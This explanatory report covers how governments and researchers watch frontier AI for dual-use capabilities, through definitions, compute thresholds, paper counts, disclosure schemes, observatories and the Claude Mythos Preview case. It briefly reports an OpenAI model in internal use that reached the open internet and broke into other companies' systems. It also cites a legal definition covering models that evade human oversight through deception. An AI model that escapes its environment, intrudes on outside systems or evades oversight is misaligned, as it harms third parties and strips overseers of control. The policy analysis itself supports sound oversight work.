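# Monitoring frontier AI research for dual-use capabilities: observatories, disclosure channels and their limits

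## What a dual-use capability is, and why governments want early warning

A dual-use capability is something an AI system can do that has legitimate uses but could also seriously harm security or public safety. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help developers fix them and attackers exploit them. Governments, research institutes and AI companies have proposed or built ways to learn of such capabilities early, especially in cyberattack, biology and chemistry. These include public observatories that gather evidence on AI development, confidential disclosure channels, legal duties to report, and government bodies that test models. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

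The public may not learn that a company's new model can help make a weapon until weeks after the company's staff get access to it. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, gave its own staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In the company's tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The public heard of it on 7 April, six weeks after staff got access.

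Some outsiders knew sooner, because Anthropic gave the model to external testers, including government organisations. A source told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that the company had also briefed senior US officials and industry figures before the release. In Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), a company official said the agencies briefed included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads American cyber defence, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Yet two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that CISA still had no access to the model two weeks after the announcement, although other agencies were using it.

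Governments want early warning because defences take time. Defenders have to patch software or improve the screening of DNA orders before an attacker can use the capability, and the time between the warning and that point is the lead time. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners partly to give defenders more of it. The model had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities within about a month, and 99 percent of them were still unfixed when *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* was published.

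Two government bodies come up throughout this subject. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. It has shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies, as it explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In May 2026, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

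### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In export control, "dual-use" describes goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise, uses the term this way, and the Centre for Future Generations adopts the same definition for its analysis of AI in *Double-edged tech*. A broader sense covers anything with a good purpose that could also do harm, whether or not it has a military use. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Usage has since widened to include malicious cyber activity and political influence operations.

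The definition of "dual-use" determines which capabilities are monitored. The narrow sense, which concerns military use, can exclude a skill that is valuable only to criminals, such as ransomware gangs. The Wassenaar and EU export rules also exempt software that is "generally available to the public", an exemption poorly suited to AI models that anyone can download. The EU's AI Act does not use the term, though it addresses some of the same risks. Proposals for monitoring AI mostly use the broad sense because the people they guard against include criminals and lone attackers.

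### The definition of 2023

American officials and researchers took much of their wording on dual-use capabilities from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order also required some developers to report to the government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, but its definition remains in other documents, such as the report on open model weights by NTIA, the US telecommunications policy agency.

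The text, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a kind of model and not a capability as such. A "dual-use foundation model" has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful across a wide range of contexts. It also shows, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Three examples follow:

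- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of potential targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

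The words "such as by" introduce the list, so it is open. Another ability that posed a comparable danger would also count.

The phrase about easy modification needs some technical background. A model's weights are the numbers, or parameters, that it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download the weights. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small and carefully chosen set of examples, and it costs very little compared with the original training. A user can fine-tune a model to add a skill or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. This is evidently why the order counted a model as dual-use even when its developer had fitted safeguards against misuse.

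A capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain, therefore has to measure abilities that the model's safeguards would otherwise block. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026) records that developers may hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed under CAISI's agreements. Anthropic similarly used a version of Mythos Preview without the training that makes the model refuse in its own biology trials.

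### Three cases

A model that finds software flaws is the easiest of the three to classify. Mythos Preview falls under the clause on cyber operations, although it was not trained on security tasks. Its skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, so a developer's intentions are a poor guide to what a model can do. One flaw it found would let an attacker crash any computer that runs the OpenBSD operating system and responds over TCP, a standard internet protocol. A tool that only points out flaws is a borderline case, because the order's wording joins discovery to exploitation and such a tool leaves exploitation to a human. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) treat exploitation as the more serious part. They were most worried that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and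 then chain them into a complete one.

By contrast, a protein design tool typically learns from protein data and does one kind of job, so it fails the tests of broad data and wide applicability, however dangerous its designs might be. It also fits the weapons clause poorly, because that clause is about non-experts, and until recently such tools were of little use to anyone without training. But NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the models MP4 and Pinal generate proteins from plain-language prompts, which opens them to people without deep expertise in protein design. It adds that the resulting enzymes do not always work and are often less efficient than natural ones. Boulanin and colleagues nonetheless list the repurposing of a biodesign tool to develop pathogens among the risks of specialised AI, and a definition built around large general models leaves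 that risk out.

The hardest case is the general model that writes good laboratory protocols. It meets every criterion for size and breadth, so whether it qualifies depends on the word "substantially". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that UK AISI found non-experts almost five times likelier to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone, which looks like a lower barrier.

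Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview are more mixed. The company asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the procedure. People who worked with Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable capability at fewer than 1.8 mistakes. The groups had only ten or twelve members each and the conditions differed somewhat (the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day), so comparisons between the models call for some caution.

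Anthropic itself stresses that there is a large gap between having even a perfect written protocol and succeeding in the laboratory. Measuring that gap is slow. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a trial in which researchers put novices in an equipped laboratory with minimal instructions and followed them over 156 hours. The novices were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Both groups had to work out for themselves which protocols to follow.

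### What vague definitions do to reporting

In 2024, researchers drafting a scheme for confidential disclosure interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia. Many of the experts independently complained that the existing definitions were too vague, and this was among the firmest points of agreement in the interviews.

Vague definitions encourage both over-reporting and under-reporting. A company that fears liability for staying silent will report anything that might qualify. For laboratory protocols, that could mean nearly every new general model, and officials will struggle to find the few reports that matter. But a company with a borderline capability, such as the maker of a protein design tool, may fear that its report would fall outside the legal protections for those who report, and may well decide that silence is safer. The researchers wanted future definitions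 to state how much capability amounts to a "serious risk", which requires better tests. They also wanted defensive uses acknowledged, and manipulation and autonomous action added to the list of capabilities.

Companies have the same trouble with their own rules. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help" capable groups make novel biological or chemical weapons. The company judged that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but conceded that on a very literal reading the model, like many others, already gives significant help simply by making people more productive. It expects to rewrite the policy. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model met the lower threshold, for known weapons, and applied its safeguards regardless.

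Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares this treatment of AI to the Wassenaar controls on sensors and lasers, and notes that the order does not define its central term. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that "advanced cyber capabilities" is also undefined, and its meaning will apparently be settled within the classified process. Officials finalised the accompanying framework for voluntary testing in August, but the White House had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's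 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown.

This may work well enough for large developers, who can ask the government whether a model is in scope. But an independent researcher who comes across something alarming has no published threshold to compare it with. The designation is also based only on cyber ability, so it excludes biological and chemical capabilities.

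### Dual-use capabilities among the risks of civilian AI

Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), classify the risks that civilian AI poses to peace and security by how the harm comes about, whether the AI is general or specialised, the domain it affects (political, cyber or physical), and whether the risk is known or speculative. Harm can come from misuse, when someone deliberately uses a technology for ends its makers would reject, or from accidents, when intended use has unintended effects. It can also be structural, when the progress of AI as a whole unsettles economies or the balance of power between states.

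Weapons and cyberattacks belong under misuse, the category where experts disagree least about likelihood. The 2023 order's clause on evading human control belongs under accident, where SIPRI's experts disagreed about both likelihood and severity. Open-weight release belongs in two categories because it can give criminals a tool and can also shift military competition between states. Withholding the weights can shift that competition too.

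The SIPRI researchers also asked a small group of recognised experts to rate their worry about AI misuse from 0 to 5, and to say whether generative AI had introduced new kinds of threat.

| Domain | Experts who gave the highest rating of concern | Experts who called generative AI "game-changing" |
|---|---|---|
| Political (surveillance, deception, persuasion) | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyber | 9 of 15 | 9 of 14 |
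| Physical | 1 of 14 | 3 of 11 |

The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, but a monitoring system for cyber and biological weapons would leave out the domain that worried this group most. The low physical score partly reflects a disagreement between professions. AI researchers tend to stress that models make dangerous knowledge easier to get, while biosecurity specialists answer that an attacker also needs intent, money and practical skill, and that past state programmes found biological weapons neither easy nor cheap to produce. The dispute over laboratory protocols is a narrower version of this disagreement.

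### Research, capabilities, use and incidents

People who call for "monitoring AI" may have any of four objects in mind, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

AI research, often published as methods, code and experimental results, can point to an ability before any product has it. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which generative AI designed new toxic molecules. Readers could learn from it that such design was possible, but not whether anyone could make the molecules or intended to.

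Showing that a particular model has a capability requires testing that model. While a company uses a model internally, before or without releasing it, outsiders can test it only if the company gives them access. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks.

Use is what people do with a model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort victims. It said the tool chose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and wrote threatening notes. A developer can detect such misuse when customers reach the model through its own service, but it can't see what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines.

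An incident is an event that caused harm or nearly did. The extortion campaign was a case of use from Anthropic's perspective and a series of incidents for the victims. Incidents can also happen without a malicious actor, when a system does damage while its owner is using it as intended.

A register of incidents can be empty even when a model in a company's data centre has a dangerous capability, and a test that finds the capability does not show whether anyone has exploited it. Research and capability tests can provide early warning because they can come before the harm, whereas a victim's report comes too late to give early warning of that capability.

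## What outsiders can see of frontier AI research

An AI company's work becomes visible to outsiders in stages. Its researchers publish papers, and the company hires staff, spends money and starts training a model on chips in a data centre. It then uses the finished model internally for a while before releasing it to customers. The early signals leave the most time to prepare defences but reveal little about what any one model can do. Testing a released model reveals far more, but by then attackers may be able to use it too.

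### The 2021 case for government monitoring

Governments used to learn about AI mainly by convening experts. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised this approach as too ad hoc and slow. They pointed out that facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard, although the underlying technologies had been in development for well over a decade. They wanted governments to track AI continuously, as they already do with inflation and road traffic.

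Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, for example by testing how well a system performs a task. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to detect changes. A government would learn little from a single count of papers on using AI for cyberattacks, but a sudden rise in that count could prompt it to spend more on cyber defence.

Their proposed monitoring included the harms of systems already in use, the volume of research on each topic, scores on standard tests, and the money, data and computing power behind new models. In their view, outside institutes could do some of the work, but governments should set the objectives and keep the core data, partly because think-tank projects can be short-lived and partly to develop officials who understand the technology. They also saw a risk that a government would set up a measurement body that never connects with policymakers.

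In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to company information. Governments would analyse what an ordinary customer could get, though they might also exchange some confidential information with industry about emerging security threats. This limit probably made the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also meant that officials normally could not examine a model until it went on sale.

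Two government bodies, UK AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, now test some models before release. Public indexes track papers, test scores and investment, and a few of them already existed in 2021. Continuous measurement inside government is much less developed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, judged in 2026 that policymakers were still poorly equipped to measure or forecast how fast AI is automating AI research. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

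Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not adopt their 2021 plan, new systems would surprise policymakers, who would then make hurried and ill-informed laws, and private companies would pay for measurement that served their own interests. The first prediction looks right in the case of Claude Mythos Preview. CISA still had no access two weeks after the announcement, and a presidential order on frontier models followed within two months. The second is partly right, because much of the evidence on automated AI research comes from the companies automating it. It is harder to know whether the plan would have prevented any of this, since no government has tried all of it.

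### Papers and preprints

A paper can reveal a method years before a product uses it. Analysts can search papers for a particular technique, count them by topic to see where researchers' attention is going, and map which institutions work together. Whittlestone and Clark favoured preprints, papers posted online before peer review, because data on journal articles can be expensive. They cited an index in which computer vision made up 31.7 percent of AI preprints in 2020 on arXiv, the largest preprint server.

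Such counts have become harder to interpret because arXiv now receives far more papers. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit, and the cap is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

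Submissions to the preprint server rose despite its author cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). One month is a short trial, and the cap is fairly loose. It applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors, so members of a large group can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed. Peer review is under similar strain. The organisers of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, defended mass rejections by citing an influx of badly written AI-generated papers (Times Higher Education, *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar*, 2026).

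Counts of papers by topic have suffered most from the drop in the effort needed to produce a paper. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over two years while total submissions doubled, so the category's share more than tripled. Some of this growth reflects the lower effort, and a count cannot show how much. In 2021 an analyst would have read the same growth as a surge of interest in AI.

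Weak papers interfere less with searches for specific content. A language model can search thousands of abstracts for, say, a new way to design toxins, and the weak papers mostly add false alarms for a human to check. The cap could create gaps, though, because a monitor that reads only arXiv will miss any extra papers that prolific authors post elsewhere. Avasthi also objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time moderators have.

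A more serious problem is that leading laboratories publish less about their methods. IFP notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size, data and compute. Disclosure has since become minimal, even among many developers who release their models' weights. IFP's main example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The technique has driven much of the recent progress, but outsiders still have a poor understanding of how using more of it affects what models can do.

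Literature scanning therefore works best where people still do research in the open. For example, in *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, cites recent papers by frontier companies and smaller groups on distributed training, which spreads the training of one model over many separate clusters of chips. A government that worries about this technique can learn a good deal about it from these papers, but much less about the abilities of the newest general models.

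### Hiring and spending

Money and staff show where a company is heading, often before it has produced a model. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that these inputs may sometimes signal important progress earlier than test scores do. They also proposed that governments estimate what large training runs cost, if only to judge whether public researchers could afford experiments on that scale.

Hiring can reveal even a secret programme. Relatively few people can advance the frontier of AI, so Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit many of the best for a secret project without anyone noticing. The purpose of a company's ordinary hiring is harder to infer. A company that hires virologists may be building a product for biologists or may want them to test its models for danger.

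Spending is also ambiguous, because the same data centre can train new models or serve existing customers. Investors pay for data centres because they expect AI to keep improving, so a large budget is better evidence of their expectations than of any capability.

Staff numbers will also become a weaker signal if AI systems do more of the research, because a company could then speed up without adding staff. IFP wants companies to publish changes in their human research staff together with changes in their use of AI for research, which would let outsiders see such a shift.

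### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a trigger for reporting because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to evaluate. Whittlestone and Clark also saw reason to monitor it because, in language models, more compute is associated with greater potential for both benefit and harm.

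A rule of thumb gives the amount:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more per parameter.

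Two hypothetical models show how the rule works with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 set this threshold in 2023, and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also uses it.

| | Large general model | Small biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion (4 × 10^11) | 7 billion (7 × 10^9) |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) | 1 trillion (10^12) |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
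| Compared with 10^26 | 48 percent of the threshold | about 2,400 times less |

The very large general model stays under the threshold, and its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to cross it. The biology model is far below the threshold. It would also have been under the 2023 order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Compute is a reasonable guide to a language model's general ability, but a poor guide to what a small model can do when its training data all come from one dangerous field.

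Outsiders often cannot apply the rule, because companies with closed models seldom publish the number of parameters or tokens. They can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The estimate is rough, because outsiders rarely know how many of the chips were training the model rather than running experiments or serving customers.

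### Why the trigger is weakening

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year as developers find more efficient methods. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, in a year it would take about 3.3 × 10^25 at the slow rate and 1.7 × 10^24 at the fast one. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would then miss new models with that capability.

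Distillation weakens the trigger further. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, and the student gains some of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. The rule of thumb counts only the student's training compute and leaves out the teacher's. A rival can also distil a model without permission by sending it many questions through its public service. IFP wants American agencies to help companies counter this.

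Developers also use a growing amount of compute after the initial training. Some goes into reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. The simple rule leaves these attempts out, so a regulator has to specify whether they count. More compute goes into running the finished model, because current "reasoning" models can work on a question for longer to get a better answer. Two users with the same model may therefore get quite different abilities from it, depending on how much they can spend. A threshold for training compute does not cover the compute used to run the model.

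Distributed training leaves the total compute unchanged, so a legal compute threshold still applies, but an observer who looks for a single huge cluster may not find one.

Barnett acknowledges that more efficient training, distributed training and longer running times can all undermine a compute threshold, but still proposes a regime based on one. The proposal goes much further than reporting, since states would prohibit training above the threshold and move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. But several of its defences also apply to a reporting duty. Regulators can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and they can make distributed training harder by limiting the size or memory of unmonitored clusters. If a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time, it may need a large cluster that the authorities already monitor.

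Chips are much easier to find than ideas, because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones and a relatively small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Another argument for using compute thresholds as a first filter is that the developers who reach a new capability first usually have the most compute, so a threshold can still identify them when it no longer catches developers who get there later.

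These replies are fairly convincing for large general models, but they do not help much with the biology model, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless models. Lowering the threshold every year also has a limit. Barnett concedes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

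### Internal models and releases

Once a model exists, its developer can test it directly, which gives better evidence of its abilities than papers, budgets or compute. Outsiders usually have to wait to do so, as most did with Mythos Preview. Barnett warns that without more visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups argued in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups welcomed AI companies' voluntary commitments to transparency but wanted independent audits to be mandatory.

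According to IFP, it would help if companies reported how their internal models score on long and messy tasks, how far those models are ahead of the ones customers can use, and how they split their compute between training, experiments and commercial service. American law requires very little of this, though California receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. IFP points out that neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act would have obliged OpenAI to disclose the incident in which a model in internal use got onto the open internet and broke into other companies' systems.

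A company's own reports have an obvious weakness, because the company chooses the tests and decides what to publish. Even an honest report can mislead. Barnett notes that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often miss important capabilities, and that their scores are hard to translate into a level of risk.

Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can look for what the tests missed, and independent researchers can compare it with its rivals. But release is the last signal to arrive, and customers may get a smaller version than the one the company uses itself, or one whose safeguards hide a dangerous ability. Some models never reach the general public. A government that tested only what an ordinary customer could buy, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed, could not have examined Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, because only selected partners had access.

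### AI that automates AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to write code, run experiments and choose which ideas to try. If this makes progress much faster, every warning described so far will come with less lead time. IFP asks readers to imagine a jump in cyber ability as large as Mythos's every week or even every day. Defenders who need months to repair their software could not keep up.

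In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and IFP later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

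The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their statement is useful evidence of what people inside the laboratories expect, but it contains no data that outsiders can use to check those expectations.

IFP tried to supply some of the missing evidence. It divided the argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building an option to slow down is a good response. It found empirical support for the first claim, though with considerable uncertainty. The other two rest more on qualitative argument.

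The best evidence for the first claim concerns software engineering. The length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take humans, has been doubling roughly every seven months. The evidence on "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, is less clear. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. The result is striking, but it comes from a single problem and a comparison with only two people.

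IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a simple forecasting model to estimate that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

It is less certain that automation is already speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but as of August 2026, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in its independent measurements.

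Data from inside the companies would help settle this. IFP suggests that they report how much compute they use for AI-designed and for human-designed experiments, how often a person reviews the AI's work, and which tasks they delegate to it. If human review became rarer while the delegated tasks became harder, outsiders would have a warning before any new model came out.

There is some disagreement about who should receive such data and whether companies should have to provide it. IFP prefers publication, so that independent experts can make their own forecasts. It thinks the commercial risk is manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical facts. It would still let companies withhold some recent breakthroughs from the public. It opposes a legal duty to publish these research metrics and would reserve legal mandates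 for matters such as risk management and incidents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to receive data on automated AI research in confidence. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would require covered developers to file a disclosure on this research every quarter and report any material change within four business days. The disclosures would centre on metrics that an auditor can check and would describe how far humans still oversee the work. In October, the group proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, a federal task force was working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

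Under a voluntary scheme, the company with the most worrying figures can withhold them. Mandatory disclosure avoids this, but confidentiality would prevent outside researchers from catching mistakes in the government's reading of the data. A model could also be used internally for six weeks, as Mythos Preview was, between two quarterly filings. The four-day rule is meant for such cases, but its value would depend on what counts as a material change. If a company had to report only changes in its research process, a sudden jump in a model's hacking ability might not qualify.

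Congress also has difficulty following frontier AI research because several committees have a claim to the subject. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls for a single committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research.

### Foreign programmes

Barnett argues that governments need to follow AI progress abroad as well as at home, to judge the overall level of risk and notice when a rival is approaching a dangerous capability. At home, Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, along with whistleblower protection. Governments could go further and interview researchers regularly or station inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. They cannot apply any of these measures to a rival's laboratories unless the rival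 agrees.

The simplest signal of foreign progress is the performance of released models. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the American frontier by around eight months. On that basis, it expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model with the abilities of Mythos by the end of 2026. This estimate gives defenders a rough deadline, but it is based on past trends, and a foreign laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use will appear further behind than it is.

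IFP wants American intelligence agencies to pay more attention to Chinese AI. The agencies would collect information on laboratory executives, leading researchers, regulators and chip companies, and bring their analysts together in one organisation. The analysts would warn senior officials when Chinese development posed an imminent risk. IFP also wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of chips and what they use them for. It compares this to tracking fissile material, and suggests using satellite images, infrared sensing, intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales records.

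A large data centre's size, power supply and heat make it hard to hide from satellites, but satellite images do not show what its chips are doing. Smuggled chips may leave no sales record, and a state may refuse inspections of its military sites. Barnett adds that a government with no secret AI programme would have trouble proving this to its rivals, who might then start secret programmes out of suspicion.

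Better technology could narrow these gaps. IFP describes using meters on a data centre's power draw to infer whether the chips are training a model or running one, without revealing the data inside. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the work to check that it matches what the operator declared. Both methods need the operator's cooperation, and neither is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI chips.

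Barnett also suggests that the United States and China voluntarily exchange information, such as the locations of major data centres and the abilities of internal models. The START treaties set some precedent, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. China or the United States could still withhold its most important model, so intelligence agencies would have to check the declarations as far as they could.

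Allied governments face a milder version of the problem, because most of the models that concern them come from American companies. Conner lists as an open question whether the Trump administration's unpublished testing framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an ally could lose early access to a model even if the company were willing to provide it.

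Watching foreign data centres is also much better for detecting when a model is being trained than when it is being used. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can therefore use them in a facility that no satellite would identify.

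## Public observatories

In AI policy, an observatory is a standing body that gathers, compares and reports evidence on AI development but has no power to command anyone. A regulator, by contrast, makes binding rules and penalises those who break them. An inspectorate can enter a site, demand documents and question staff. An intelligence service collects information without its target's consent and reports secretly to its own government. An observatory relies on what companies, governments and researchers publish or volunteer, and it usually makes its findings public, so attackers can read them too.

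An observatory's lack of power is a diplomatic advantage. Few states would let foreign inspectors into their AI laboratories, but many will nominate a scientist to an international panel. Supporters therefore think rival governments could agree on an observatory early.

### The Global AI Observatory

The most detailed early plan came from a group led by Geoff Mulgan of University College London and Thomas Malone of MIT. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, they complained that people knew very little about what was happening in AI, even though the field was founded on data. They thought countries could agree on an observatory at once and would need one before regulating AI more seriously. The observatory would have six activities, which differ greatly in how well they would reveal a capability that someone could turn into a weapon.

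| Activity | What the observatory would do | Would it reveal a weaponisable capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Record harmful events in a standard form, with details of how the developer trained and tested the system | Sometimes, but often after the harm |
| Registry of important systems | List the AI applications with the largest social and economic effects, and ideally set rules for access to models | Yes, if the rules let outsiders test the models |
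| Shared data | Combine figures on spending, geography, research fields and uses | No, only where effort is going |
| Working groups on impacts | Study subjects such as jobs, education, media and healthcare | Not unless someone adds a group on security |
| Policy options | Draft model laws that countries can adapt | No |
| Annual report | Analyse the state of AI and forecast technologies likely to arrive within two to three years | In general terms, without identifying a model |

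Mulgan and colleagues argued that the incident database could help countries reduce the threat of someone using AI to create a dangerous pathogen, by keeping a structured record of related incidents. But the first serious biological entry might be an outbreak. The database would be more useful for near misses during a company's own tests. For example, when an OpenAI model in internal use broke into other companies' systems, the incident revealed a hacking ability without any criminal involved. The observatory would learn of such a case only if the developer or a victim reported it.

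The registry is more promising, although its selection rule could miss dangerous models that have few users. The observatory would choose systems by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with them and the stakes. In its first weeks, Claude Mythos Preview would have scored low on the first two measures because only Anthropic's staff and a few outsiders could use it. The observatory would have to weight the stakes heavily to include such a model, and someone would already have to know what they were. Access rules would solve this problem by letting independent testers examine models, but an observatory cannot enforce them, so companies would have to agree to them or national laws would have to require them.

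Forecasts offer the most lead time. A warning in 2023 that models would soon find and exploit software flaws on their own could have led governments to hire more defenders, but it could not have shown those defenders which flaws to fix.

The proposal also included rewarding whistleblowers, as the US government does, and collecting observations from thousands of scientists and citizens. Whistleblowers are the only source in the proposal that could reveal an unreleased model against its developer's wishes. Scientists and citizens would be better at noticing unexpected abilities after release.

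### The climate panel as a model

Mulgan and colleagues took much of their inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. Its scientists assess the published literature and do no original research. Government representatives then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so governments share an account of the science that they have all accepted.

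Shortly before the first international AI safety summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested a narrower version in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Their proposed International Panel on AI Safety would be staffed and led by computer scientists and researchers instead of diplomats. It would track which models existed, what they could do, who was deploying them and how they might develop over the next three years, with the explicit aim of providing early warning.

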